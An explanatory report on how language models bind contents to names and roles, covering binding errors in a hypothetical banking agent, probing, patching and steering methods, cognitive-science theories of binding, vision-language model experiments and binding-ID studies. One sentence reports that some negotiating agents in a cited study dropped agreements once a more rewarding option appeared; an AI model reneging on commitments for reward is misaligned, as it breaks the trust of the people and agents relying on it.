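# How language models bind contents to symbols, and whether binding errors make agents act on the wrong thing

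## What binding is and how it is tested inside a language model

Binding in a language model means representing that a particular content goes with a particular symbol, name, role or place, for as long as the context requires. The context is all the text the model has to work from. Suppose a bank has connected a language model to its software so that the model can carry out requests as well as write text, which makes the system an agent. The context says that Ann's account is 4417 and Ben's is 4471. A clerk asks the agent to close Ann's account, but it closes Ben's.

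Closing an account was the right kind of action, and 4471 is a real account, but it isn't Ann's. This is a misdirected action, meaning an action of a sensible kind that uses the wrong tool, option, value or target. The model may have mixed up Ann and Ben, but the bank's log would look the same under at least four different faults.

The model may never have represented that Ann goes with 4417, or it may have represented that she goes with 4471. This is a *formation error*, and it can lead the model to close Ben's account even if every later step works perfectly. The model may instead have represented both pairs correctly but retrieved Ben's number when asked for Ann's account, which is a *retrieval error*. Or it may have selected the right account but written the number wrongly, which is an *output-mapping error*. This is easy to imagine here because 4417 and 4471 differ only in the order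 of their last two digits. In a multiple-choice test, the equivalent error is settling on the right answer but printing the wrong letter.

The remaining possibility is *reference ambiguity*, which involves no error inside the model. Suppose Ben holds 4471 jointly with his wife, who is also called Ann. The request now fits two accounts, so there is no right pairing for the model to hold, and 4471 was a guess. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) call a mention ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has applied everything in the instruction and the records. They class any concrete action taken in that state as unsafe, because the agent has guessed at something the user never specified.

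The right repair depends on the fault. If there are two Anns, a better model does not help, and the agent has to ask which one is meant. If the fault is an output-mapping error, ordinary software could copy the number from the selected record so that the model never has to write it. The other two faults are harder to tell apart. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) points out that a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the pairing or held it and failed to use it. If the model lacked the pairing, somebody has to supply it, either again or more clearly. If the model held it, a monitor with access to the model's internal state might catch the error and correct it before the agent acts. Restating "Ann's account is 4417" just before the request could help in both cases, so an improvement after restating it does not show which fault occurred.

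### From the prompt to the account number

To tell these faults apart, we need to look at how the model gets from the prompt to a number. Most of today's AI assistants run on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. An account number may also be one token or several.

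The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of layers. The running vector at each token, which the layers read from and add to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

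Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head compares a "query" vector at the current token with a "key" vector at every token up to that point, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information from those tokens to the current token's stream.

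After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities from which the system picks the next token. The system then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. In the accident at the bank, the system picked, at a single position, the token that led to 4471 instead of the one that would have led to 4417.

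Two features of this design limit where a pairing can be. The first is the difference between weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user. Activations are vectors that the model computes afresh from the weights and the text of each prompt. The weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because the training text stated it many times, but they cannot store Ann's account number, because training ended before anyone typed it. A pairing that first appears in the prompt must therefore be, as *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) puts it, "in the activations, rather than in the weights". Ravulapalli and colleagues draw new random pairs for every trial, so that a name carries no information about its content and memory from training cannot explain a correct reading.

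The second constraint is that attention only reaches backwards. In "Ann's account is 4417", the vector at the number can take up information about Ann, but the number comes too late to affect the vector at "Ann". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that models gather the information about a group of related items at the group's last token, where later tokens can retrieve it. Experiments on binding therefore often examine the token that completes a pair and the last token of the question.

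### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers use three main tests on these internal vectors. All three need direct access to the vectors, so outsiders can run the tests only on models whose weights are public. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (weights), and Ravulapalli and colleagues studied models with 410 million to 14 billion. These experiments do not show whether the strongest closed systems bind in the same way.

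A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's vectors. The researcher runs the model on many prompts with different names and numbers, records the vector at a chosen layer and token, fits a linear map from that vector to the right number, and tests the map on new prompts. Suppose the probe correctly reads 4417 from a run in which the model answered 4471. The right pairing then seems to have been present in the model but not used in its answer. Such a held-but-unused binding is evidence against a formation error.

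However, the probe may have succeeded by detecting only which numbers occur in the prompt, or which came last, rather than who owns each one. Ravulapalli and colleagues guard against this by keeping the list of pairs fixed and changing only the name in the question. With K pairs in the list, a probe that detects only presence or recency will be right one time in K, while a probe that detects the pairing will give the number that belongs to the name in the question. In the bank example, its output should change from 4417 to 4471 when the clerk asks about Ben. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is available in the vector, and the later layers may never use it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may be too simple for the form the information takes. Researchers disagree about how much more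 a successful probe proves.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, directly tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. It replaces the vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run and checks how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves a vector from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the saved vector substituted for the original. If the output becomes "Paris", the vector carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. If the output stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else.

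Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying vectors from a run that works into a run that fails shows which vectors are sufficient to restore the right behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the working one shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does not break it. Some models also have backup heads, which take over part of the work when an experimenter disables the usual heads, and these make an important component look less important than it is.

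Patching also cannot separate explanations that predict the same output for the chosen pair of prompts. If a patch at the last token of the clerk's request changes the output from 4471 to 4417, the vector may have carried the name "Ann", the instruction to take the first account listed, or the finished answer. Researchers can separate these with a different second prompt, which lists Ben's account as 5208 and then Ann's as 5280, and again asks to close Ann's. They copy the vector at its last token into a run on the original prompt. If the output is 5280, the vector already contained the answer. An output of 4417 suggests that the vector carried Ann's name, which belongs with 4417 in the original prompt. If the output is still 4471, the vector may have carried a position in the list, because Ann is second in the new prompt and 4471 is second in the original, or the patch may have had no effect.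 Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using longer lists, in which each hypothesis about what the model uses predicts a different word and none predicts the word the model gives without a patch.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state to push its output in a chosen direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the push. A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the vectors from runs that show the desired behaviour and subtract the average from runs that do not. If the push changes the answer, and a random vector of the same length does not, there is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. That is weaker than showing that the model normally gets its answer this way.

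In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test cases in the two versions of the task, against about 2% for comparable edits in other directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. These results show that the edit replaced the value the model used in its next computation.

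Ordinary steering gave different results in their tests, which had a Qwen model turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the median difference between the model's own vectors in runs with intact examples and runs with scrambled ones. When scaled down to that size, they had very little effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit counts as changing the model's state only if later computation uses the new value as that state. In the bank example, this suggests making the edit and then asking a different question that depends on the same pairing, such as who owns account 4417. An edit that only pushed the model towards the token "4417" would not produce the owner's name.

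None of the three tests detects reference ambiguity. The clerk's request is ambiguous because the bank has two customers named Ann and the wording fits both. Counting the accounts that fit the request reveals this ambiguity.

### What authors mean by "binding failure"

Papers do not use the term "binding" consistently, and two that report "binding failures" may have measured quite different things. Babu and Indukuri define an "entity binding failure" by its outcome, as any case in which the agent picks the right tool but applies it to the wrong target. Any of the faults described above could produce that outcome.

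Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use "binding" in a much narrower sense. They call an error a "gating" failure if the token with the highest logit is not a possible answer, such as a punctuation mark, and a "binding" failure if it is a possible answer but the wrong one. They place both failures at a late stage, after the model has encoded the correct value. The logits alone are not enough to show this, because a model that had paired Ann with 4471 from the start would also give 4471 the highest logit. Karim and colleagues therefore use a probe as evidence for the late stage.

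Other papers use the term more broadly. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to agents that fail to match a reworded instruction to an object they have already come across. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, uses "referential binding failures" for cases where two agents agree on how to divide a supply and then submit different quantities. Some of those agents dropped the agreement once a more rewarding option appeared, which looks more like a change of plan than a binding error.

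In this report, "binding" means only the pairing of a content with a symbol. An error is called a formation, retrieval or output-mapping error when there is evidence of the stage at which it arose. When the evidence shows only that an agent acted on the wrong thing, the error is called a misdirected action, even if the original paper used the term "binding failure".

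## How cognitive science explained binding and binding errors

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about binding decades before transformers existed. Suppose a network has one unit that becomes active for John, one for loving and one for Mary. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both activate all three units, so the activations represent who and what is involved, but not who loves whom. Similarly, if the bank's agent held only the four items Ann, Ben, 4417 and 4471, it would have no information about which number belongs to which person.

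### Who loves whom

Using separate units for separate roles, such as one for John as the lover and another for John as the loved, only partly solves the problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed why in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of connectionism, which tries to explain the mind through networks of simple connected units instead of rules that operate on symbols. Role units can represent "John loves Mary". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the unit for Mary as object is the same whether she is loved or hated. A designer could add units for "the one who loves Mary", "the one who hates Sally" and so on, but the network would then need about as many units as the language has sentences.

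Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is from systematicity. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that the same parts can fill different positions. If each thought were a single unstructured pattern, there would be no clear reason for the two abilities always to come together. They also bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

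They conceded that a network could have structured thoughts if it implemented a conventional symbol-processing computer. But they argued that the network would then be the hardware, and the symbols would still explain the thinking. Connectionists therefore needed a network that could have structured thoughts without implementing a conventional computer.

An older argument for structured thoughts starts from the claim that people can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences. In 1986 the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had objected that people in fact get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". That objection does not apply to the systematicity argument, which needs only short sentences. David Chalmers answered Fodor and Pylyshyn more directly in 1990. He trained one network to compress sentences into vectors and another to turn the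 vectors for active sentences into the vectors for their passive versions. The second network worked on new sentences without first decoding their vectors into words, so it was sensitive to structure even though the vectors did not contain the words as separate parts.

### Storing pairs as a sum of products

The reply that bears most on binding errors came from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, because it includes an exact account of when retrieval fails. Smolensky describes any structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. At the bank, a customer's name is a role and the account number is its filler. The network has a vector for each. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, it multiplies every element of $f$ by every element of $r$, which gives a grid of numbers called the tensor product, $f \otimes r$. To store several pairs,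 it adds the grids together:

$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

To find out what goes with a role, the network multiplies the stored grid by a query vector $u$:

$$M u = \sum_i (r_i \cdot u)\, f_i$$

Each filler comes back in proportion to $r_i \cdot u$, the overlap between its own role and the query.

Suppose Ann holds account 4417, and Ben now shares account 4471 with a third customer, Cara. Two perpendicular vectors of length one, A and B, stand for 4417 and 4471. If the three names also have perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then a query with Ann's vector overlaps only with Ann's role, and the network returns A exactly, however many other pairs it has stored.

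Now let the names resemble one another. Ann is $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, Ben is $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and Cara is $r_3 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. All three vectors still have length one, but Ann's overlaps with each of the others by 0.6. Querying with Ann's vector gives

$$M r_1 = 1 \cdot A + 0.6 \cdot B + 0.6 \cdot B = A + 1.2B$$

The result is closer to B than to A, so an agent that picks the nearest account closes 4471. The mistake happens because Ben and Cara have the same filler, so their contributions add up. Neither alone would have caused it, since 0.6 is less than 1.

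The right pairing was in the store all along. With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the stored grid is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $u_1 = (1, -0.75, -0.75)$ has an overlap of 1 with Ann's role and 0 with each of the other two. With this query, the bottom row becomes 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the memory returns A exactly. The error is purely one of retrieval, because a better query corrects it without any change to the memory.

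Smolensky proves that such a query exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the network uses the role itself as the query, the wrong filler $f_j$ comes back with a strength, relative to the right one, of

$$\frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{r_i \cdot r_i} = \cos\theta_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert r_j\rVert}{\lVert r_i\rVert}$$

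where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two roles. The exact query has a cost. To construct it, the network needs to know all the other roles in use, and because $u_1$ is about 1.46 times as long as $r_1$, it also amplifies any random noise in the store by that factor.

The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how many pairs can be stored. If the roles are random directions in N dimensions, the average intrusion from one other pair is about $\sqrt{2/\pi(N-1)}$. With a thousand dimensions that is about 0.025, so the intrusions from roughly 40 pairs add up to the strength of the right answer. Smolensky calls this a very conservative estimate, since in practice positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. Retrieval gets gradually worse as pairs are added, with no fixed limit on their number.

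Tensor products can still run into the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. If the only roles are "first" and "second", storing the pairs *ab* and *cd* together gives the same sum as storing *ad* and *cb*. Smolensky solves this by using more specific roles, such as "the one just before b", which are also built by multiplication. This removes the need for a ready-made unit for every sentence, but the grids become very large. With a thousand numbers for each filler and each role, binding one filler to one role takes a million numbers, and a three-way product takes a billion.

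Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the structure in a tensor product was not real. When a computer stores the symbols for "John loves Mary", the symbol for John is physically there and can affect what the computer does next, whereas the vector for John does not exist separately inside a tensor product until something extracts it. They added that a network can use tensor products but does not have to, so systematicity remains unexplained. The second objection seems stronger to me, but neither changes the calculation that retrieves a vector from a tensor product.

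### Rival accounts and their errors

Vector symbolic architectures keep the multiplication but avoid the huge grids. In Tony Plate's 1995 version, the network folds the grid back into a vector of the original length by adding up its diagonals. It can then store a pair, or a whole list of pairs, in the same space as a single item. The retrieved vector is always noisy, even for roles that are quite different from each other, so the network has to compare it with a list of known items and choose the nearest. Errors should therefore increase with the number of pairs, and the wrong answer should usually be the filler of another stored pair or something that resembles the right one.

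Another family of theories explains binding by when units fire. In the model that Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde published in 1993, the units for "John" and "lover" fire together, and the units for "Mary" and "loved" fire together a moment later. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak used the same idea in 1997 to model how people draw analogies. This method needs no multiplication, and the same "John" unit can serve in any role. But only a few groups can fire at separate moments before the cycle begins again. If there are too many, two groups fire at the same moment and the network can no longer separate them. The limit depends much more on how many things the network is tracking at once than on how similar they are. Researchers dispute whether brains bind this way. Pieter Roelfsema argued in 2023 that neurons can mark what belongs together by firing faster, with no need for synchrony.

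In pointer theories, the mind tracks which object is which separately from what each object is like. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens a temporary "object file" for each thing it is tracking and collects the thing's features there. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished, the empty shapes moved, and then a letter appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had earlier appeared in that same shape than if it had appeared in a different one. Zenon Pylyshyn, who co-wrote the attack on connectionism, similarly proposed that a small number of visual indexes point to objects without describing them. If a pointer goes to the wrong object, all of that object's features should be retrieved together. Someone who saw a red square and a blue circle and tried to report the square would then report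 a blue circle, not a blue square.

### What people get wrong

People do sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another, at least under pressure. In *Illusory conjunctions in the perception of objects* (1982), Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. The main task was to report the digits, which kept attention away from the letters. People then named whatever letters and colours they had seen. They often gave one letter the colour of another, much more often than they reported a colour that was not in the display. The same thing happened when people only had to match displays without naming anything, so they were not just mixing up words. Treisman's explanation was that the visual system registers colours and shapes separately and needs attention, directed at one place at a time, to join them.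 On this account, the mistakes are what this report calls formation errors.

Some of these reports may have been guesses. If you saw red, blue, an X and a T but did not notice which letter was which color, you would often guess a false pair. Gregory Ashby and colleagues argued in 1996 that the usual way of counting illusory conjunctions was flawed. They proposed that the errors come from uncertainty about where each feature is, and their model fitted new data better than one based on Treisman's theory.

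Similar mistakes turn up in memory a second or so later. Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain (2009) showed people up to six coloured squares, removed them, marked one of the positions, and asked people to choose on a colour wheel the colour that had been there. Earlier researchers had treated answers far from the right colour as random guesses. Bays and colleagues noticed that many of them clustered around the colours of the *other* squares, so they fitted a mixture of three kinds of answer:

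$$p(\hat\theta) = (1-\beta-\gamma)\,\phi(\hat\theta-\theta) + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(\hat\theta-\theta_i) + \frac{\gamma}{2\pi}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the colour the person chose, $\theta$ is the right colour, the $\theta_i$ are the colours of the $m$ other squares, and $\phi$ is a bell-shaped curve. The share of swaps is $\beta$ and the share of pure guesses is $\gamma$. Swaps became more common with more squares, and many answers that had looked like forgetting were swaps.

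Psychologists have argued since then about what causes swaps. On the storage view, the memory has the wrong colour at that position, or has lost the link between colour and position. On the retrieval view, the pairs are intact but the cue is imprecise, so somebody who remembers positions only roughly will sometimes look up the neighbouring square. Sebastian Schneegans and Bays built a retrieval model in 2017 that explains why people swap more often between items that are close together. This is the same interference Smolensky described, with position as the role. Michael Pratte defended a third view in 2019, that people who have forgotten the item knowingly guess one of the colours they do remember.

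Behaviour alone cannot easily distinguish the three accounts, because a swap produces the same wrong colour under all of them. Matteo Alleman and colleagues (2024) therefore examined recordings from neurons in monkeys doing two tasks of this kind. They found that swaps arose when the animal selected the wrong item from a memory that held both correctly, with no consistent evidence of errors in encoding or storage. This is the best direct evidence for the retrieval view, though it comes from monkeys and short lists. Researchers now look for the same kind of evidence inside language models.

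Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) describes everyday errors in what people do. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, and another put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Norman called these misdirected actions description errors. The person knows where the shirt should go, but the description guiding the action is something like "an open container", and the toilet fits it. On this account, the knowledge is intact but the query is too vague, so these too are retrieval errors. They are not cases of reference ambiguity, since the person's intention did settle which container was meant. Norman worked from anecdotes, so his collection shows what such slips look like but not how often they happen.

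### The same tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so researchers can give them much the same tests as people. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. These models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, and their pattern of errors is more informative.

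One test was visual search. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right, with 4 to 50 other objects in the image. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that only the combination of colour and shape identified it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People show the same contrast when they have to answer quickly.

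In another test the models listed all the objects in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which make it easy to report a yellow X by mistake. The more triplets a scene contained, the more errors the models made. When the researchers put pairs of objects in three separate images instead of one, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% for reporting all the features, and from 80% to 91% for identifying how the objects in a pair were related.

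I think these results are good evidence for interference between objects, but weaker evidence for the full human account. The score for scene descriptions counted every kind of error, including missing objects, and not just false combinations. In a counting task, the models did worst when all the objects were identical. No colour can be paired with the wrong shape in that case, so the difficulty must be in keeping the individual objects apart. The comparison with hurried people is also loose, because the search prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering.

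Campbell and colleagues also argue that the errors suggest the models reuse the same codes for green and for L in many combinations, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must be able to do. If a model had a separate code for every combination, such as one for "green L" and an unrelated one for "green T", the objects could not interfere in this way. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, later checked this inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, by comparing its vectors for objects that share a colour, a shape, both or neither. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable codes and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate codes. During search, the model's attention also went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

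None of this shows whether the right pairs were missing or only hard to retrieve. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) addressed that question in Qwen2-VL-7B in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. They found that the model's middle layers compute the position of the object it is about to describe, and its later layers use that position to retrieve the colour and shape. When they swapped only the position signals of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93% to 99%. They compare these signals to Pylyshyn's visual indexes.

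The position signals were weaker in images whose objects shared features. In a grid of sixteen objects, the model identified the missing object 79% of the time when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they were not. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the vector at the last token with an average from images that had distinctive objects and the target in the same place. Accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, which closed about half of the gap, and the experiment doesn't explain the rest. The average carried the target's position but came from images with other objects, so the colours and shapes in the corrected answers must have come from the model's own representation of the original image. The original mistakes in those cases were therefore retrieval errors, because the features were available but the model had retrieved them from the wrong position.

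*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced the position signal to its source in five open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. Most of it comes from the vision encoder, which processes the image and passes the result to the language model. The encoder spreads this signal across the background as well as the objects. The language model adds a weaker signal of its own. Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on ordinary photographs, which suggests that in many failures the information was present but too weak to determine the answer.

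A model can register in detail which features belong together and then lose much of that information in a summary. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer with no language model attached. Each image had 18 objects in various combinations of six colours and six shapes, and the researchers measured how much a probe could reduce uncertainty about which combinations were present. A probe using all the image tokens removed 92.2% of that uncertainty, but the best probe using only the single token that summarises the image removed 48.5%.

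After setting aside what follows just from knowing which colours and shapes are present, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of the binding information from the summary token, while a probe that could multiply elements of the vector together recovered 37.9%. With linear probes alone, the token would have seemed to contain almost no bindings. The result also counts against the token storing a plain tensor product of colour and shape, because the network would already have done the multiplication and a linear probe should be able to read the pairs. The multiplying probe worked nearly as well when Huang and colleagues restricted it to comparing a "colour" part of the vector with a "shape" part. I suspect, though the experiment does not test this, that the token records roughly where each colour and each shape is, and that the probe finds red squares by checking whether "red" and "square" are in the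 same place.

If crowding causes the errors, examining objects one at a time should help, as it does for people. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer search questions directly, and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both were almost perfect on images like those in training, which had a single target. With several targets, which ought to be easier, only the copy that listed the objects still did well. In a counting task with more objects than the training images had, the direct copy's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger counts. Writing the list probably helps because it puts each pairing into the text, where the model can read it without searching the crowded image again. The method needs specially prepared training examples for each task, so it is not yet a general solution.

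### What to look for in a transformer

These theories predict different internal computations when a language model is asked who owns account 4417. A model could also use more than one method.

- If the model stores tensor products, a linear probe should be able to read whether a particular pair is present. Wrong answers should come from names whose vectors resemble the one in the question, especially when several of those names share the same content, and a corrected query should recover the right answer.
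- A vector symbolic code should also be readable by a linear probe, but errors should grow with the number of pairs even when the names are nothing like each other.
- A transformer has no firing times, so synchrony in the literal sense is impossible. The nearest equivalent is a shared tag on a name and its content, such as the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt propose. Exchanging two tags should exchange two answers, whatever the contents are.
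- With pointers, the model should work out a position first and fetch the content later. A misplaced pointer should bring back everything about the wrong customer, so that the agent gets Ben's account number, Ben's address and Ben's balance together.
- If Treisman's account carries over, errors should instead mix details from different customers. They should be most common when records share many details, and going through the records one by one should reduce them.

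## Names, attributes and program variables in short texts

The most direct tests of shared tags in language models use texts so short that the models nearly always answer correctly. Feng and Steinhardt ran the first of these tests in 2023, mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open model that Meta released that year. Later researchers have confirmed much of what Feng and Steinhardt found, but have revised the pair's account of what the tags contain and how models use them.

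### Binding IDs

In their main task, Feng and Steinhardt tell a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. The model's weights supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Thailand with Bob. Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching internal tag, a *binding ID*. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" would carry the tag for pair 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" the tag for pair 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model would select the country with the same tag.

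On this account, the vector at "France" contains no information about Alice. Suppose another prompt begins by saying that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. An experimenter replaces the vectors at "France" in the first prompt with those at "Italy", in every layer, and changes nothing else. If the vectors at "Italy" contained the information that Italy goes with Carol, the model could not use them to answer a question about Alice. If they contain only "Italy" and "pair 0", the model should now place Alice in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt found that the patched-in country did become the likely answer for the original name. When they also patched in the name, the model paired the new name with the new country, and it gave all the countries roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old name. They call this property *factorizability*.

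Feng and Steinhardt found little evidence for a simpler explanation, that the model pairs each name with the country closest to it in the text. This was easy to test in LLaMA because of how it handles position. Whenever attention compares two tokens, the model rotates their query and key vectors by an angle that depends on where the tokens are, rather than storing position in the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change where a vector appears to be without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the pairing depended on apparent position, the answers should have swapped too, but they barely changed. Countries that appeared later did become slightly more likely, whoever the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards recent text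 and correct for it in their accuracy scores.

They then tried to isolate the tags. Their guess was that the model combines a content with its tag by simple addition. For an attribute $a$ (a country) and an entity $e$ (a name) in pair $k$, this means

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is its tag. The tag on a name and the tag on its country can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match. The experiments could not separate a tag from its content, but they could estimate the difference between two tags. Subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second, over 500 samples, cancels out the countries and leaves

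$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags without changing the countries. The table shows the share of answers that still matched the original prompt.

| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
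| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

An accuracy near zero means that the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the edit had only damaged the pairing, the model would have chosen between the two countries at random and been right about 50% of the time. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, as expected if the model only checks which tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In the bank example, a similar edit to one set of tags would make the agent close Ben's account even though every record in its context was still correct.

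The edits also changed answers that depend less directly on the pairing. In a harder task for the larger LLaMA-65B, the prompt said that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, and the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan. The model had to say which colour Elizabeth likes. Without edits, it was right 73% of the time for one person and 79% for the other. Exchanging either set of tags reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71% and 77%. The model therefore used the new pairing in later reasoning, which is the standard Shih and colleagues set for a real change of state.

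Feng and Steinhardt also built artificial tags for LLaMA-13B by mixing the tag differences in various proportions. Most mixtures worked, even those with negative proportions, if the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%.

Tags from one task often worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in a version of the capitals task with three pairs and put in replacements. Replacements from the same task gave an accuracy of 88%. Those from prompts that listed all the names before all the countries gave 87%, those from prompts about favourite foods 80%, and those from prompts about coloured shapes 71%. Random replacements gave 31%, close to the one-third expected from guessing. The edits also worked better in larger models in both model families tested, LLaMA and Pythia.

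They found one exception at the time, a multiple-choice task in which the model seemed to join each answer letter directly to its text. They did not establish what in the prompt determines which tag a pair gets.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag largely records the order in which things are mentioned. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, then asked what one of the boxes contained. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, a single direction sorted the vectors by the order in which the boxes were mentioned, whatever their letters. Dai and colleagues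 call a vector's place in this order its *ordering ID*. They found the same pattern in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

Moving a vector along this direction changed the model's answer. In one example, with a question about Box Z, moving it one to six steps produced the answers "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Stone was second in the list of objects, and the coat, which was fourth, never came up. Dai and colleagues explain the repeated map and the skipped coat by saying that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range and sometimes jumps over one.

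The direction might have encoded how many tokens came before a box rather than the box's place in the order. Dai and colleagues tested this by putting filler phrases such as "I see that" in front of the list, which moved every box further along without changing the order. Values along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The boxes also stayed sorted by order along the direction when the researchers gave boxes at different places in the order the same token position.

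This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's position test, which moved the vectors after the model had computed them. By then, the vector at "Thailand" already encoded that it was the second country, and changing its apparent position did not remove that information.

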